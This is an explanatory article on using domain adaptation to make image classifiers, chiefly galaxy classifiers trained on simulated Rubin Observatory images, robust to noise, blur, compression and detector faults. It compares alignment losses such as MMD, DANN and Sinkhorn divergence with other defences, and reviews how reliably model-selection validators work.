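# Domain adaptation as a defence against natural data perturbations, compared with architecture, augmentation and probabilistic modelling

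## What are natural perturbations, and why do they mislead trained models?

Natural perturbations are untargeted changes to data, such as noise, blur, compression or a dead detector pixel, that arise when an instrument records a measurement or software processes it. A person may barely notice them, yet they can ruin the predictions of a machine-learning model that did well on its training data. Domain adaptation is a family of training methods that use examples of the altered data, usually without labels, to make a model work on that data too. Researchers apply it to medical images, remote sensing data and driving in changing weather, as Pandya, Patel and colleagues note in *SIDDA* (2025). They also use it in astronomy, where the noise in an image depends on how long the telescope observed.

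*DeepAdversaries* (Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained to sort simulated galaxies into spirals, ellipticals (smooth, rounded systems) and mergers (galaxies in collision). The training images imitated the exposure time that a sky survey by the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will have built up after ten years. The network classified the ten-year image of one spiral correctly, but it labelled a noisier image of the same galaxy, with one year's exposure, a merger. When the researchers changed a single pixel, chosen for its effect, in the ten-year image, the network labelled the galaxy an elliptical. Accuracy over the whole test set fell from 72% on the ten-year images to 43% on the one-year images.

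The galaxy is identical in both exposures. Light arrives as separate photons at random times, so the count in a pixel that should collect N photons varies by about √N. Ten times the exposure collects ten times the light but increases the scatter only about 3.2 times, so the one-year image is roughly three times noisier relative to its signal. The real survey began in June 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026), so its images are still relatively noisy, and a network trained on them now will have to process cleaner ones later.

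### How instruments and software alter an image

Photon noise, also called Poisson noise, adds an independent random error to every pixel. It does the most harm in the faintest parts of the image, such as the outer arms of a spiral galaxy.

Blur spreads the light of each point over its neighbours and removes fine structure. The point spread function, which is the shape each point spreads into, depends on the telescope's optics and the air above it. In a radio telescope made of many antennas, it also depends on which antennas are working. *Towards a Robust Machine-Learning Pipeline for 21-cm Cosmology Data Analysis I* (2025) therefore tests its network by deleting antennas at random from the array that produced the training images.

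Lossy compression rounds pixel values to levels a distance δ apart, which introduces an error with variance δ²/12. According to measurements cited in *Two bits about lossy compression* (2026), rounding raises the noise already in the image by 0.26% when δ is a quarter of that noise, and by 4.1% when δ equals it. JPEG degrades astronomical data more because it compresses a very wide range of brightness into 256 levels. *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1). Enhancing deep-learning models* (2026) reports that in images from the European space telescope Euclid, JPEG roughly preserves the overall contrast but loses the fine gradations.

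Other faults badly corrupt a few pixels and leave the rest unchanged. Readout errors include crosstalk, in which a bright star leaves a ghost in the pixels that a neighbouring amplifier reads, and bleed trails, in which a saturated pixel spills charge into its neighbours. Cosmic rays are energetic particles that strike the detector and leave bright dots or streaks where the sky has none. Dead and otherwise bad pixels return a wrong value whatever light falls on them. The *Hector Galaxy Survey* (2025) found that between 0.024% and 0.169% of the pixels on each of its four detectors were bad, and that cosmic rays significantly affected many of its 30-minute exposures. At those rates, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the size of the galaxy images above, would contain between two and seventeen bad pixels on average.

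Observatories remove much of this before anyone analyses the images. The Rubin software first removes dark current (signal that builds up without light), amplifier offsets and crosstalk, as *The LSST Science Pipelines Software* (2026) describes. But an exposure in *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026) shows a bright star with marks on both sides where the correction subtracted too much crosstalk. Even in images already corrected for the instrument, a star-finding network can still mistake leftover noise, such as cosmic rays, for real signals, according to *Detection and classification of astronomical sources with Astro-RetinaNet in crowded stellar fields* (2026). *A bestiary of low-level electrical artifacts in SPHEREx flight data* (Fazar, Zemcov and colleagues, 2026) describes artifacts in the first survey of NASA's SPHEREx space telescope that the team had not anticipated,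 so nobody could have put them into a training set beforehand.

### Accidents and attacks

An adversarial attack is also a small change to an input, but one that somebody has deliberately searched for. The altered pixel in the opening example came from a one-pixel attack. In this attack, a program starts with a set of candidate changes, combines them into new candidates, and keeps a new one only if it raises the network's score for a chosen wrong class more than its parent did. Ćiprijanović and colleagues cite earlier work in which one-pixel attacks changed the predicted class of about 68% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and about 16% in ImageNet, a collection of larger ones.

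*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines corruption robustness and adversarial robustness in terms of the error set, the inputs a model gets wrong. Robustness to random corruption is the probability that a randomly corrupted image falls outside the error set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that no point within a fixed distance of a clean image is in the error set. Corruption tests therefore measure an average over perturbations, while adversarial attacks search for the worst one.

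People who worry about detector faults study the worst case because there are so many possible faults. A small image has 10,000 pixels, and a fault could set any of them to many different brightnesses. If a thorough search finds no single pixel that flips the prediction, no dead pixel will flip it either. A successful attack shows that a harmful pixel change exists, but not how often it would occur by chance. Ćiprijanović and colleagues use the attack as a stand-in for cosmic rays, dead pixels and compression, but it fits compression poorly because compression changes nearly all pixels slightly, while the attack changes one pixel a lot.

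### Distribution shift and latent space

The labelled data used to train a model form the source domain, and the data it meets in use, usually unlabelled, form the target domain. In the galaxy experiment, the source is the ten-year images and the target is the one-year images. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. *A self-regulated convolutional neural network for classifying variable stars* (Pérez-Galarce, Martínez-Palomera et al., 2025) formally defines the main kinds. Here, x denotes the input, y the label, and S and T the source and target.

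- Covariate shift: $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$ while $p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x)$. Astronomers identify bright gamma-ray sources more easily than faint ones, so a classifier trained on identified sources learns from brighter objects than it will later meet.
- Label shift: $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$ while $p_S(x|y) = p_T(x|y)$. Active galaxies outnumber pulsars almost ten to one among identified gamma-ray sources, so a classifier trained on equal numbers of each will report too many pulsars.
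- A changed relation between input and label: $p_S(y|x) \neq p_T(y|x)$. The same map of cosmic matter implies one set of physical parameters if gravity alone shaped it and another if exploding stars and black holes also pushed gas around.

Both gamma-ray examples come from Amerio, Malyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Search for dark matter subhalos among unassociated Fermi-LAT sources*. The third comes from Lahiry, Bayer and Villaescusa-Navarro (2025), in *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe*, who trained a network on gravity-only simulations and tested it on simulations that include gas. In the simulations with gas, stellar explosions and black holes smooth out small clumps of matter. The training simulations lacked this process, so the network wrongly attributed the smoothing to a lower value of σ8, which measures how clumpy the universe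 is. Its R² score for σ8 dropped close to zero, about as accurate as always guessing the average. Its estimates of the total amount of matter, which depend on larger structures, remained accurate.

Natural perturbations are usually classed as covariate shift. Pandya and colleagues classify noise, blur and differences between telescopes this way, which is fair for mild perturbations because a slightly noisier spiral galaxy is still recognisably a spiral. The term fits strong perturbations badly. Enough blur erases a faint spiral's arms and leaves a smooth blob that in sharp data would almost certainly have been an elliptical. The same image x now has different probabilities for each class y, and no training method can recover arms that the image no longer contains.

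The effect of a shift on a prediction depends on how the network represents its input. Zhao and Ting (2026) explain in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* that a network first transforms an observation x into an internal description h = f(x), then computes its output from h. The space of these descriptions is called the latent space. For the galaxy network it has 256 dimensions, whereas each image contains 30,000 numbers (100 by 100 pixels in three colours). The last layers divide the latent space into one region per class, and a perturbation causes an error when it moves h across a border between regions. Ideally, h would record the galaxy's shape and ignore photon noise, which is a nuisance for this task in Zhao and Ting's terminology. But regular training uses only labelled source data, so it doesn't train the network to ignore kinds of variation that are absent from those images.

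### Why a tiny change can flip a prediction

Ford and colleagues explain the fragility with a piece of geometry. Suppose a model separates two classes by a flat boundary, and a clean image lies on the correct side at distance d. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to each of the image's n numbers. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation s, however large n is. The error rate m is the probability that this number exceeds d, so m = Φ(−d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

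$$d = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(m).$$

If s = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and the boundary lies at distance 0.23. The typical length of the noise is s√n, which is about 17 for a galaxy image of 3 × 100 × 100 numbers. A model can therefore withstand 99% of random changes of length 17 and still fail under a change about seventy times shorter, if the shorter change points straight at the boundary. This gap arises because the image has so many pixels that random noise has almost no chance of pointing at the boundary. With only three numbers in the input, the typical noise would have length 0.17 and the gap would disappear.

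Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured the noise level at which a network errs 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with an attack that follows the network's gradients. For most images, the distance they found was close to the formula's prediction. In one case, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph, at s = 0.08, as a miniature poodle. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong class succeeded at 0.024, so the formula gives only the rough scale of the distance. A classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, guarantees that at least half of the *noisy* images lie within −sΦ⁻¹(m) of an error, whatever the shape of the error set, as long as m is below one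 half.

The direction of a natural perturbation can thus matter more than its size, and structured changes may be worse than random ones. JPEG compression seems to be an example. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images. It classified 57% of very noisy test images correctly, but only 10% of the versions distributed as JPEG files, although a person can hardly see the difference. Its prediction for one picture changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%.

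The geometry explains one-pixel flips less well. If a flat boundary at distance 0.23 depended equally on all 30,000 numbers, a change to only the three colour values of one pixel would need a length of about 23 to reach it, far more than is possible in the galaxy experiment, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. So when a one-pixel attack succeeds, either the image was already much closer to the boundary or the network depends heavily on a few pixels. A model could therefore become more resistant to one-pixel attacks without handling noise any better.

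Adversarial attacks are also an imperfect stand-in for natural perturbations because they probably overstate the harm. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found in a controlled visual task that ordinary test errors cluster near the true border between classes, on images that people also find harder, whereas adversarial errors occur almost everywhere. When they restricted the attacks to inputs that the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared.

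### Four defences

Domain adaptation trains a network on labelled source data and target data together. Its main form, alignment, makes the latent distributions of the two similar. Domain adaptation needs a sample of the perturbed data, but it doesn't need labels for that sample or a description of the perturbation.

A different architecture can build a known regularity, such as a symmetry, into the network. In an equivariant network, rotating or reflecting the image changes the internal features in a fixed, known way. The designer needs to know the symmetry but not the perturbation, so any protection against noise is a by-product.

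Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples with their labels unchanged. It requires knowing in advance how to produce the perturbation, which the SPHEREx team did not know for its unexpected artifacts.

Probabilistic modelling makes a model represent its own uncertainty, so that it can assign low confidence to an input unlike anything in its training data. This requires no advance knowledge of the perturbation, but it can only flag a prediction as unreliable, not correct it, and it does so only if the model's uncertainty rises on perturbed data.

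## How does domain adaptation make two sets of data look alike to a model?

Alignment adds a second term to the regular training objective. This term measures how far apart the source and target images are in latent space, and training reduces it together with the classification error.

### One training step

In the galaxy example, the ten-year images are the source and the one-year images are the target. Each training step starts by passing a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images through the same network, with the same weights. For each image, the network computes a latent vector, and from that vector a probability for each class.

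The label loss uses only the source images. For each one it takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, so a probability of 0.7 costs 0.36 and a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01. The alignment loss uses the latent vectors of both batches and no labels. The total is

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}},$$

where λ sets how much alignment counts. With λ = 0 this is regular training. Ćiprijanović and colleagues settled on λ = 0.05 after trying several values. The training program computes how L depends on each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L, and moves on to the next pair of batches.

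The label loss changes every layer of the network, whereas the alignment loss changes only the layers that produce the latent vectors. The output layer, which sets the borders between classes, therefore learns from source labels alone. A noisy spiral gets the right label only if training has moved its latent vector into the region where those of the clean spirals lie.

Many image networks use batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales each internal feature by its mean and spread over the current batch. If the source and target images went through separately, the layer would rescale them by different amounts. Pandya and colleagues therefore join the two batches into one, pass it through the network, and split the latent vectors afterwards. They also begin with a warm-up phase that uses only the label loss, so that the latent space already separates the source classes before alignment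 starts.

The same recipe works for tasks other than classification. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, apply it to simulation-based inference, where a network estimates a probability distribution over physical parameters. They replace the label loss with the negative log-probability of each simulation's true parameters and leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

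### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(a,b) = \exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how fast it falls. If s and s′ are latent vectors of source images, and t and t′ latent vectors of target images, then

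$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t,t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s,t)].$$

This is the mean similarity within the source, plus the mean similarity within the target, minus twice the mean similarity between them. If the two distributions are identical, all three means are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, only identical distributions give zero.

Suppose the latent space has one dimension and σ = 1. The source points lie at 0 and 1, the target points at 2 and 3. Two points at distance 1 have similarity 0.607, at distance 2 they have 0.135, and at distance 3 they have 0.011. Within the source there are four ordered pairs, counting each point paired with itself, and their mean similarity is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803. The target gives the same value. The four cross-pairs have distances 2, 3, 1 and 2, and a mean similarity of 0.222. So

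$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.803 + 0.803 - 2 \times 0.222 \approx 1.16.$$

If the target points move to 0.5 and 1.5, the terms within each domain stay the same, the mean cross-similarity rises to 0.743, and the squared MMD falls to about 0.12. It doesn't reach zero because the points still don't coincide. Some implementations leave out the self-pairs, which removes an upward bias in small samples, but the estimate can then fall below zero, as it would here, to −0.27.

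MMD works poorly when the kernel is too narrow or too wide. If the target points lay at 10 and 11, the kernel would be too narrow: all cross-similarities would be practically zero and the squared MMD would be 1.61. Moving the target one unit closer would barely change that value, so the gradient would be too small to guide training. With a very wide kernel, MMD barely reflects differences in shape, because for large σ its square is approximately the squared difference between the two means divided by σ². Ćiprijanović and colleagues address both problems by combining Gaussian kernels of several widths.

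A network that mapped every image to a single point would also have an MMD of zero. Only the label loss keeps the classes apart, so the latent space can collapse if λ is too large.

### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training (DANN) needs no kernel. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, attach a second, smaller classifier to the latent space. This domain classifier receives a latent vector h and outputs D(h), the probability that the image came from the target domain. Its loss is

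$$L_d = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{source}} \log\big(1 - D(h_i)\big) - \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{\text{target}} \log D(h_j),$$

where n and n′ are the numbers of source and target images. Domain labels cost nothing, because everyone knows which batch an image came from.

The domain classifier trains to lower $L_d$. The layers that produce the latent vectors train to lower the label loss and to raise $L_d$. Their weights θ change by the rule

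$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta}\right),$$

where μ is the size of the step. The minus sign inside the bracket is the only departure from ordinary training. In the general formula above, the alignment loss is thus −$L_d$. When the domain classifier can do no better than guess, it outputs 0.5 for everything and its loss is 0.69 per image.

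Programmers implement the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer between the latent space and the domain classifier. This layer passes the latent vector forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, when the program works out how each weight affected the loss. Suppose that source vectors lie near 0 and target vectors near 2, and that D(h) = 1/(1 + e^{−(h−1)}). A target image at h = 2 gets D = 0.73, which gives a loss of 0.31. The loss has a slope of −0.27 in h, so ordinary training would raise h and make the domains easier to tell apart. Reversing the sign lowers h instead, moving the target image towards the source images.

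The original version of the layer, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), multiplies the gradient by −λ instead. There, λ weakens only the reversed gradient, whereas in the update rules of Ganin and colleagues it also slows the domain classifier's learning. Two implementations of "DANN with λ = 0.1" may therefore behave differently.

Ganin and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem. The source data consisted of 300 points in two interlocking half-moons, one per class. The target data were a similar but unlabelled set, rotated by 35°. A small network with 15 hidden neurons separated the source classes but misclassified part of the rotated set. With the domain classifier attached, the same network classified every point in both sets correctly.

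The domain classifier's error rate e also gives a measure of the distance between the domains, 2(1 − 2e). It is 0 when the classifier guesses at random and 2 when it makes no errors. A weak classifier may fail to separate domains that are far apart. The measure is then too low, and training stops improving the alignment too early. Ganin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee requires the domain classifier to be at least as flexible as the part of the network that predicts labels.

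Elsemüller and colleagues list two drawbacks of DANN: its opposed objectives can make training unstable, so that it fails to converge, and it requires extra design choices, such as the design of the domain classifier. They also note that λ has a different effect in MMD and DANN because the two losses have different scales, so a good value for one method can't be assumed to suit the other.

### The Sinkhorn divergence

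Optimal transport treats the source and target latent vectors as two piles of sand and finds the lowest-cost way to move the first pile onto the second. A transport plan π lists the mass $\pi_{ij}$ sent from each source point i to each target point j, with all of the source mass sent and every target point receiving its full share. The cost C of moving a unit of mass is typically the distance or the squared distance. If the source points are at 0 and 1, the target points are at 2 and 3, and the cost is distance, the mass moves 2 units on average and the transport cost is 2. For targets at 10 and 11, it is 10. Unlike the Gaussian MMD, the transport cost keeps growing as the sets move apart, so it still provides a useful gradient for training when they are far apart.

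The exact optimum is expensive to compute. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, use a cheaper version with an added entropy term:

$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(S,T) = \min_\pi \left[\sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, C(s_i,t_j) + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij} \log\frac{\pi_{ij}}{a_i b_j}\right].$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the shares of mass at each point, and ε sets the strength of the regularisation. The second sum, the entropy term, is zero when every source point spreads its mass over all target points in proportion to their shares, and it grows as the plan becomes more selective. With two points on each side, a strict one-to-one pairing adds 0.69ε. The term therefore makes the best plan more spread out, and it also allows a short loop to find that plan. The loop starts from the weights $a_i b_j e^{-C/\varepsilon}$,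 rescales them so that every source point sends out its share $a_i$, then rescales them so that every target point receives its share $b_j$, and repeats. Ten or twenty rounds are usually enough unless ε is very small.

Blurring introduces a bias, because moving a distribution onto itself no longer costs nothing. For the points 0 and 1 and ε = 1, the cheapest plan from the set to itself costs 0.38. A network that minimised $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ would therefore not reproduce the other distribution but a shrunken copy of it. In the extreme of very large ε it would pull all points into one. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts the two self-costs:

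$$S_\varepsilon(S,T) = \mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(S,T) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(S,S) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(T,T).$$

Feydy and colleagues proved that for the usual costs this quantity is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

As ε grows, the entropy term spreads the plan more evenly over all cross-pairs, and $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(S,T)$ approaches their mean cost. The divergence then approaches the mean cost between the domains minus half the mean cost within each, which is half of a squared MMD that uses the negative cost, −C, as its "similarity". In this table, the source points are at 0 and 1, and C is the distance. The last column keeps growing with distance because it uses this similarity, while the first levels off because it uses a Gaussian one.

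| Target points | Squared Gaussian MMD, σ = 1 | Transport cost (ε → 0) | Sinkhorn, ε = 1 | Sinkhorn, ε → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 1.61 | 10 | 9.62 | 9.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.16 | 2 | 1.62 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

A small ε preserves the geometry of transport but requires more computation and more samples. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018) compares how the error of each distance shrinks with the sample size n. For exact transport in d dimensions it can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$, while for MMD it shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. In a latent space of 256 dimensions, halving the error of exact transport at that worst-case rate would take 2²⁵⁶ times as many images. The Sinkhorn divergence has the same $n^{-1/2}$ rate as MMD, with a constant that depends on ε. As a rule of thumb, Feydy and colleagues put its computing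 time at 20 to 50 times that of MMD.

Pandya and colleagues vary ε during training, setting it to 5% of the largest distance between any source and target vector in the batch, with a minimum of 0.01. Early on, when the domains are far apart, the regularisation is strong and the loss behaves more like MMD. As the domains approach each other, the loss behaves more like true optimal transport.

Some methods align the domains without such a loss. In *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement*, Karatsiolis and Kamilaris (2025) train one network on labelled source images while also feeding target images through its batch normalisation layers, so that their stored means and spreads reflect the target. A second network reuses the first one's output layer and learns to reproduce its latent vectors on images from both domains. They report better accuracy than earlier methods on standard sets of artificially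 corrupted images. Their theoretical explanation is less convincing, because it assumes that batch normalisation removes the correlations between features, but rescaling each feature separately leaves those correlations in place.

### Class-aware alignment and self-training

All three losses ignore which class a latent vector belongs to. Suppose source ellipticals lie at 0 and source spirals at 1, while target spirals lie at 0 and target ellipticals at 1. The two sets of points coincide, so the MMD and the Sinkhorn divergence are zero and a domain classifier does no better than chance, but the network misclassifies every target image. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) describes a milder form of this problem, in which a single domain classifier aligns the distributions as wholes and ignores the separate clusters inside them.

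Class-aware alignment matches the domains class by class. Since the target has no labels, these methods use the network's predictions. Conditional adversarial alignment (CDAN) gives the domain classifier the latent vector combined with the predicted class probabilities, so it compares source spirals with presumed target spirals. Joint MMD applies the kernel to several layers at once, including the predictions.

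Self-training uses the network's own predictions on the target images, called pseudo-labels, as training labels. One variant, ATDOC, takes each pseudo-label from the image's nearest neighbours in latent space, which smooths out isolated mistakes. A related method, information maximisation, rewards predictions that are confident for each image but varied over the whole set. With three classes, its score is at most log 3 ≈ 1.10, and it is zero if the network confidently classifies every image as a merger.

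None of this would fix the swapped example. The network would confidently predict "elliptical" for the target spirals at 0, and the predicted classes would match the source perfectly. These methods help when most of the first predictions are right and the remaining images lie near the correct cluster. Strong noise can make most of the first predictions wrong. The galaxy network classified 43% of the one-year images correctly before adaptation, so more than half of its first pseudo-labels would have been wrong.

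Benchmark results are mixed too. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, reran algorithms from 20 papers under equal conditions, using target labels to choose the best settings. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, an unadapted network averaged 62.6% accuracy, joint MMD 64.6%, MMD 65.0%, DANN 65.7% and CDAN 66.0%. The best method, MCC, which sharpens the network's own predictions on the target, reached 69.8%. The order changed on handwritten digits pasted onto colour photographs, where DANN reached 93.8% and CDAN 88.1%, but MCC only 63.1%, compared with 57.7% for the unadapted network. Using predicted classes therefore helped in some cases and hurt in others, perhaps partly because the first predictions differed in accuracy.

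### Choosing λ and the stopping point without target labels

None of the methods so far specifies how strongly to align the data or when to stop. In one experiment, Elsemüller and colleagues got their best estimates at an intermediate degree of alignment, a "sweet spot" beyond which the latent vectors lost information about the parameters. In ordinary machine learning, researchers would find that point by measuring accuracy on labelled examples held back from training. That check is unreliable in domain adaptation because, as *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) explains, the target has no labels and the source does not represent the target.

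Pandya and colleagues let the network learn the balance during training. Their total loss is

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{label}}}{2\eta_1^2} + \frac{L_{\text{align}}}{2\eta_2^2} + \log|\eta_1\eta_2|,$$

where η₁ and η₂ are trained along with the weights. The logarithm prevents the network from lowering the total simply by making both of them large. For a fixed loss, the best value of η² is the loss itself, so the smaller loss gets the larger weight. A further rule, η₂ ≥ 0.25 η₁, caps the weight on alignment at 16 times the weight on classification. This removes λ but not all tuning, since the researchers still adjusted the length of the warm-up for each experiment. They then keep the version of the network with the lowest sum of label loss on held-out source images and alignment loss. That rule needs no target labels, but the swapped galaxies would pass it perfectly.

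Researchers have proposed many other scores, known as validators, that need no target labels. Deep embedded validation (DEV) averages the network's losses on source images, giving more weight to those that resemble target images. Soft neighbourhood density is higher when each target image has many close neighbours in the latent space. Reverse validation trains a second model in the opposite direction, from pseudo-labelled target images to source images, and checks it against the true source labels. This doubles the training time.

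Yet few researchers used them. Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021, 35 of which had published code. In 33 of those 35, the code selected models at least partly by using target labels. Six papers named reverse validation, DEV or importance-weighted cross-validation (an older relative of DEV), but the code for five of the six selected models by target accuracy. The survey *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) had already noted that results obtained this way are an upper bound on how well a method could perform.

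The practice made new algorithms look better than they were, partly because few papers retuned the older methods they compared against. On the Office-Home task with the widest gap, papers from 2021 reported beating DANN by an average of 20.3 points. When Musgrave and colleagues tuned every algorithm the same way, by trying 100 random settings, the widest lead was 7.9 points.

They then tested how well models can be selected without target labels, using 1.36 million measurements taken during training. On the digit task, the best model had an accuracy of 95%. Selecting by the information-maximisation score gave a model with 54%, and selecting by soft neighbourhood density gave one with 10%, no better than guessing. That last model had probably squeezed all target images into one cluster, which produces a high density score. Some combinations of algorithm and score did much better. With the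 algorithm fixed as MCC, selecting its settings by DEV lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points on average. But most combinations varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks the loss from poor selection exceeded the differences between algorithms.

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), which compared eight validators on a million saved models, reported that most papers still selected models by target labels despite this criticism. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects its own model without labels in one set of experiments, but the accuracy given there for every competing method is the best one according to the target labels.

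The problem is still unsolved. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, trained over 80,000 models with ten algorithms on brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images, and scored them with 13 validators. Averaged over eleven transfers between domains, the best model for each transfer had an accuracy of 84.5%, close to the 87.5% of networks trained on labelled target data. Good adapted models therefore existed, but the validators did not reliably select them. Even the best validator for each transfer selected a model that was on average 6.4 points less accurate than the best one, and 10.6 points less accurate in one case. These figures are optimistic, because identifying the best validator required target labels. In one transfer between two sets of brain scans, an information-maximisation validator selected an MCC model with an accuracy of 76.2%, but when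 choosing among unadapted models it selected one with 84.2%.

Validators fail most clearly when comparing different algorithms. On the same brain scans, the ranking by source loss agreed moderately with the true ranking among models from a single algorithm (a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement). Among the top-scoring models from all algorithms, the correlation was −0.04. Differences between hospitals, scanners and patient groups are broader than added noise, so the losses in performance may be smaller for mildly perturbed images. But no validator worked consistently across the transfers, and researchers can't tell in advance which one will work on a new target.

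Combining many models recovers part of the loss. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) use each validator to choose one model per algorithm, average the chosen models' predictions, and select the single model whose predictions agree most with that average. On seven transfers, this reduced the gap to the best available model from 9.3 points with the best single validator to 6.4. The method depends on most of the chosen models being roughly right. In the larger study, Xiong and colleagues used the averaged predictions directly, and on one chest X-ray transfer this scored 55.1%, barely above chance for two classes, while the best single model reached 82.9%.

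A few target labels help more reliably. In the larger study, selecting the model with the highest accuracy on 25 labelled brain scans, or on 5% of the validation images for the other organs, gave 79.5% on average, slightly better than the 78.2% from the best validator for each transfer. With only five scans, or 1% of the images, it gave 74.8%. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021), which introduced soft neighbourhood density, also describes a small labelled set as reasonable for methods that are hard to tune. Musgrave and colleagues object that anyone who has target labels should also train on them, which means the problem is no longer unsupervised. The same objection applies when researchers can simulate the perturbation. They can measure accuracy on labelled source images with added noise, but they could also train on those images, which is data augmentation.

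## What did the tests on noisy and damaged galaxy images show?

*DeepAdversaries*, the source of the galaxy example, is the most direct test of alignment against natural perturbations. It followed three studies in which the same group trained networks to tell merging galaxies from others. In *DeepMerge* (Ćiprijanović, Snyder and colleagues, 2020), a network trained on clean simulated images classified only 47% of noisy ones correctly, about as good as guessing. *Domain adaptation techniques for improved cross-domain study of galaxy mergers* (Ćiprijanović, Jenkins and colleagues, 2020) then used alignment to raise accuracy on noisy images to 77–79%. *DeepMerge II* (Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues, 2021) tried the same methods on real photographs.

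### The galaxies and the networks

For the new experiment, Ćiprijanović and colleagues took 14,312 spirals, 8,151 ellipticals and 2,542 mergers from IllustrisTNG100, a computer simulation of a large volume of the universe. To even out the classes, they made four extra copies of each merger by flipping it in two directions and rotating it by 90° and 180°, which brought the mergers to 12,710 images and the total to 35,173. They then randomly split all the images into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

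The labels came from a formula rather than human judgement, based on two statistics of a galaxy's light. The Gini coefficient G is 0 when the light is spread evenly over the pixels and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of it. M₂₀ measures how far the brightest fifth of the light lies from the galaxy's centre. A galaxy counts as a merger if G > −0.14 M₂₀ + 0.33. Otherwise it is an elliptical if G > 0.14 M₂₀ + 0.80, and a spiral if not. Two nearly identical galaxies on opposite sides of a boundary get different labels, which probably keeps even a good network's accuracy well below 100%.

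Every galaxy appears in both domains, once with ten years' exposure and once with one year's. The one-year exposure is 552 seconds through each of two redder filters and 240 seconds through a green one. Both versions have the same blur from the atmosphere and the telescope, so they differ only in noise. The researchers then clipped the most extreme 0.1% of pixel values at each end and stretched the brightness scale to bring out faint features. Clipping would also dim many real cosmic-ray hits, because it limits how bright any single pixel can be.

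The tests used two networks. The smaller one has three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and 1.2 million adjustable weights. The larger one, ResNet18, is a standard image network with 11.2 million weights. Each network was trained in the regular way on the labelled ten-year images and, separately, with alignment, which added the unlabelled one-year images and an MMD loss with λ = 0.05.

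### Accuracy on noisy images

| Network and training | Ten-year images | One-year images | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, regular | 72% | 43% | 29 |
| ResNet18, aligned | 82% | 66% | 16 |
| Small network, regular | 70% | 48% | 22 |
| Small network, aligned | 69% | 57% | 12 |

After regular training, ResNet18 was 43% accurate on the noisy images, little better than the 41% or so it would have scored by labelling every image a spiral. It labelled most of them mergers. Ćiprijanović and colleagues write that it misclassified 88% of a sample of 250 noisy images as mergers, but a network with 43% accuracy can't be wrong that often. Presumably it labelled 88% of the sample mergers, and more than a third of those labels were correct.

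In the earlier studies, noise had the opposite effect. The network in *DeepMerge* recognised only 3% of the mergers in noisy images and classified nearly everything as a non-merger. It is therefore hard to predict which class a network will wrongly favour, even when the perturbation is plain noise, and correcting the output with a fixed rule would not work across tasks.

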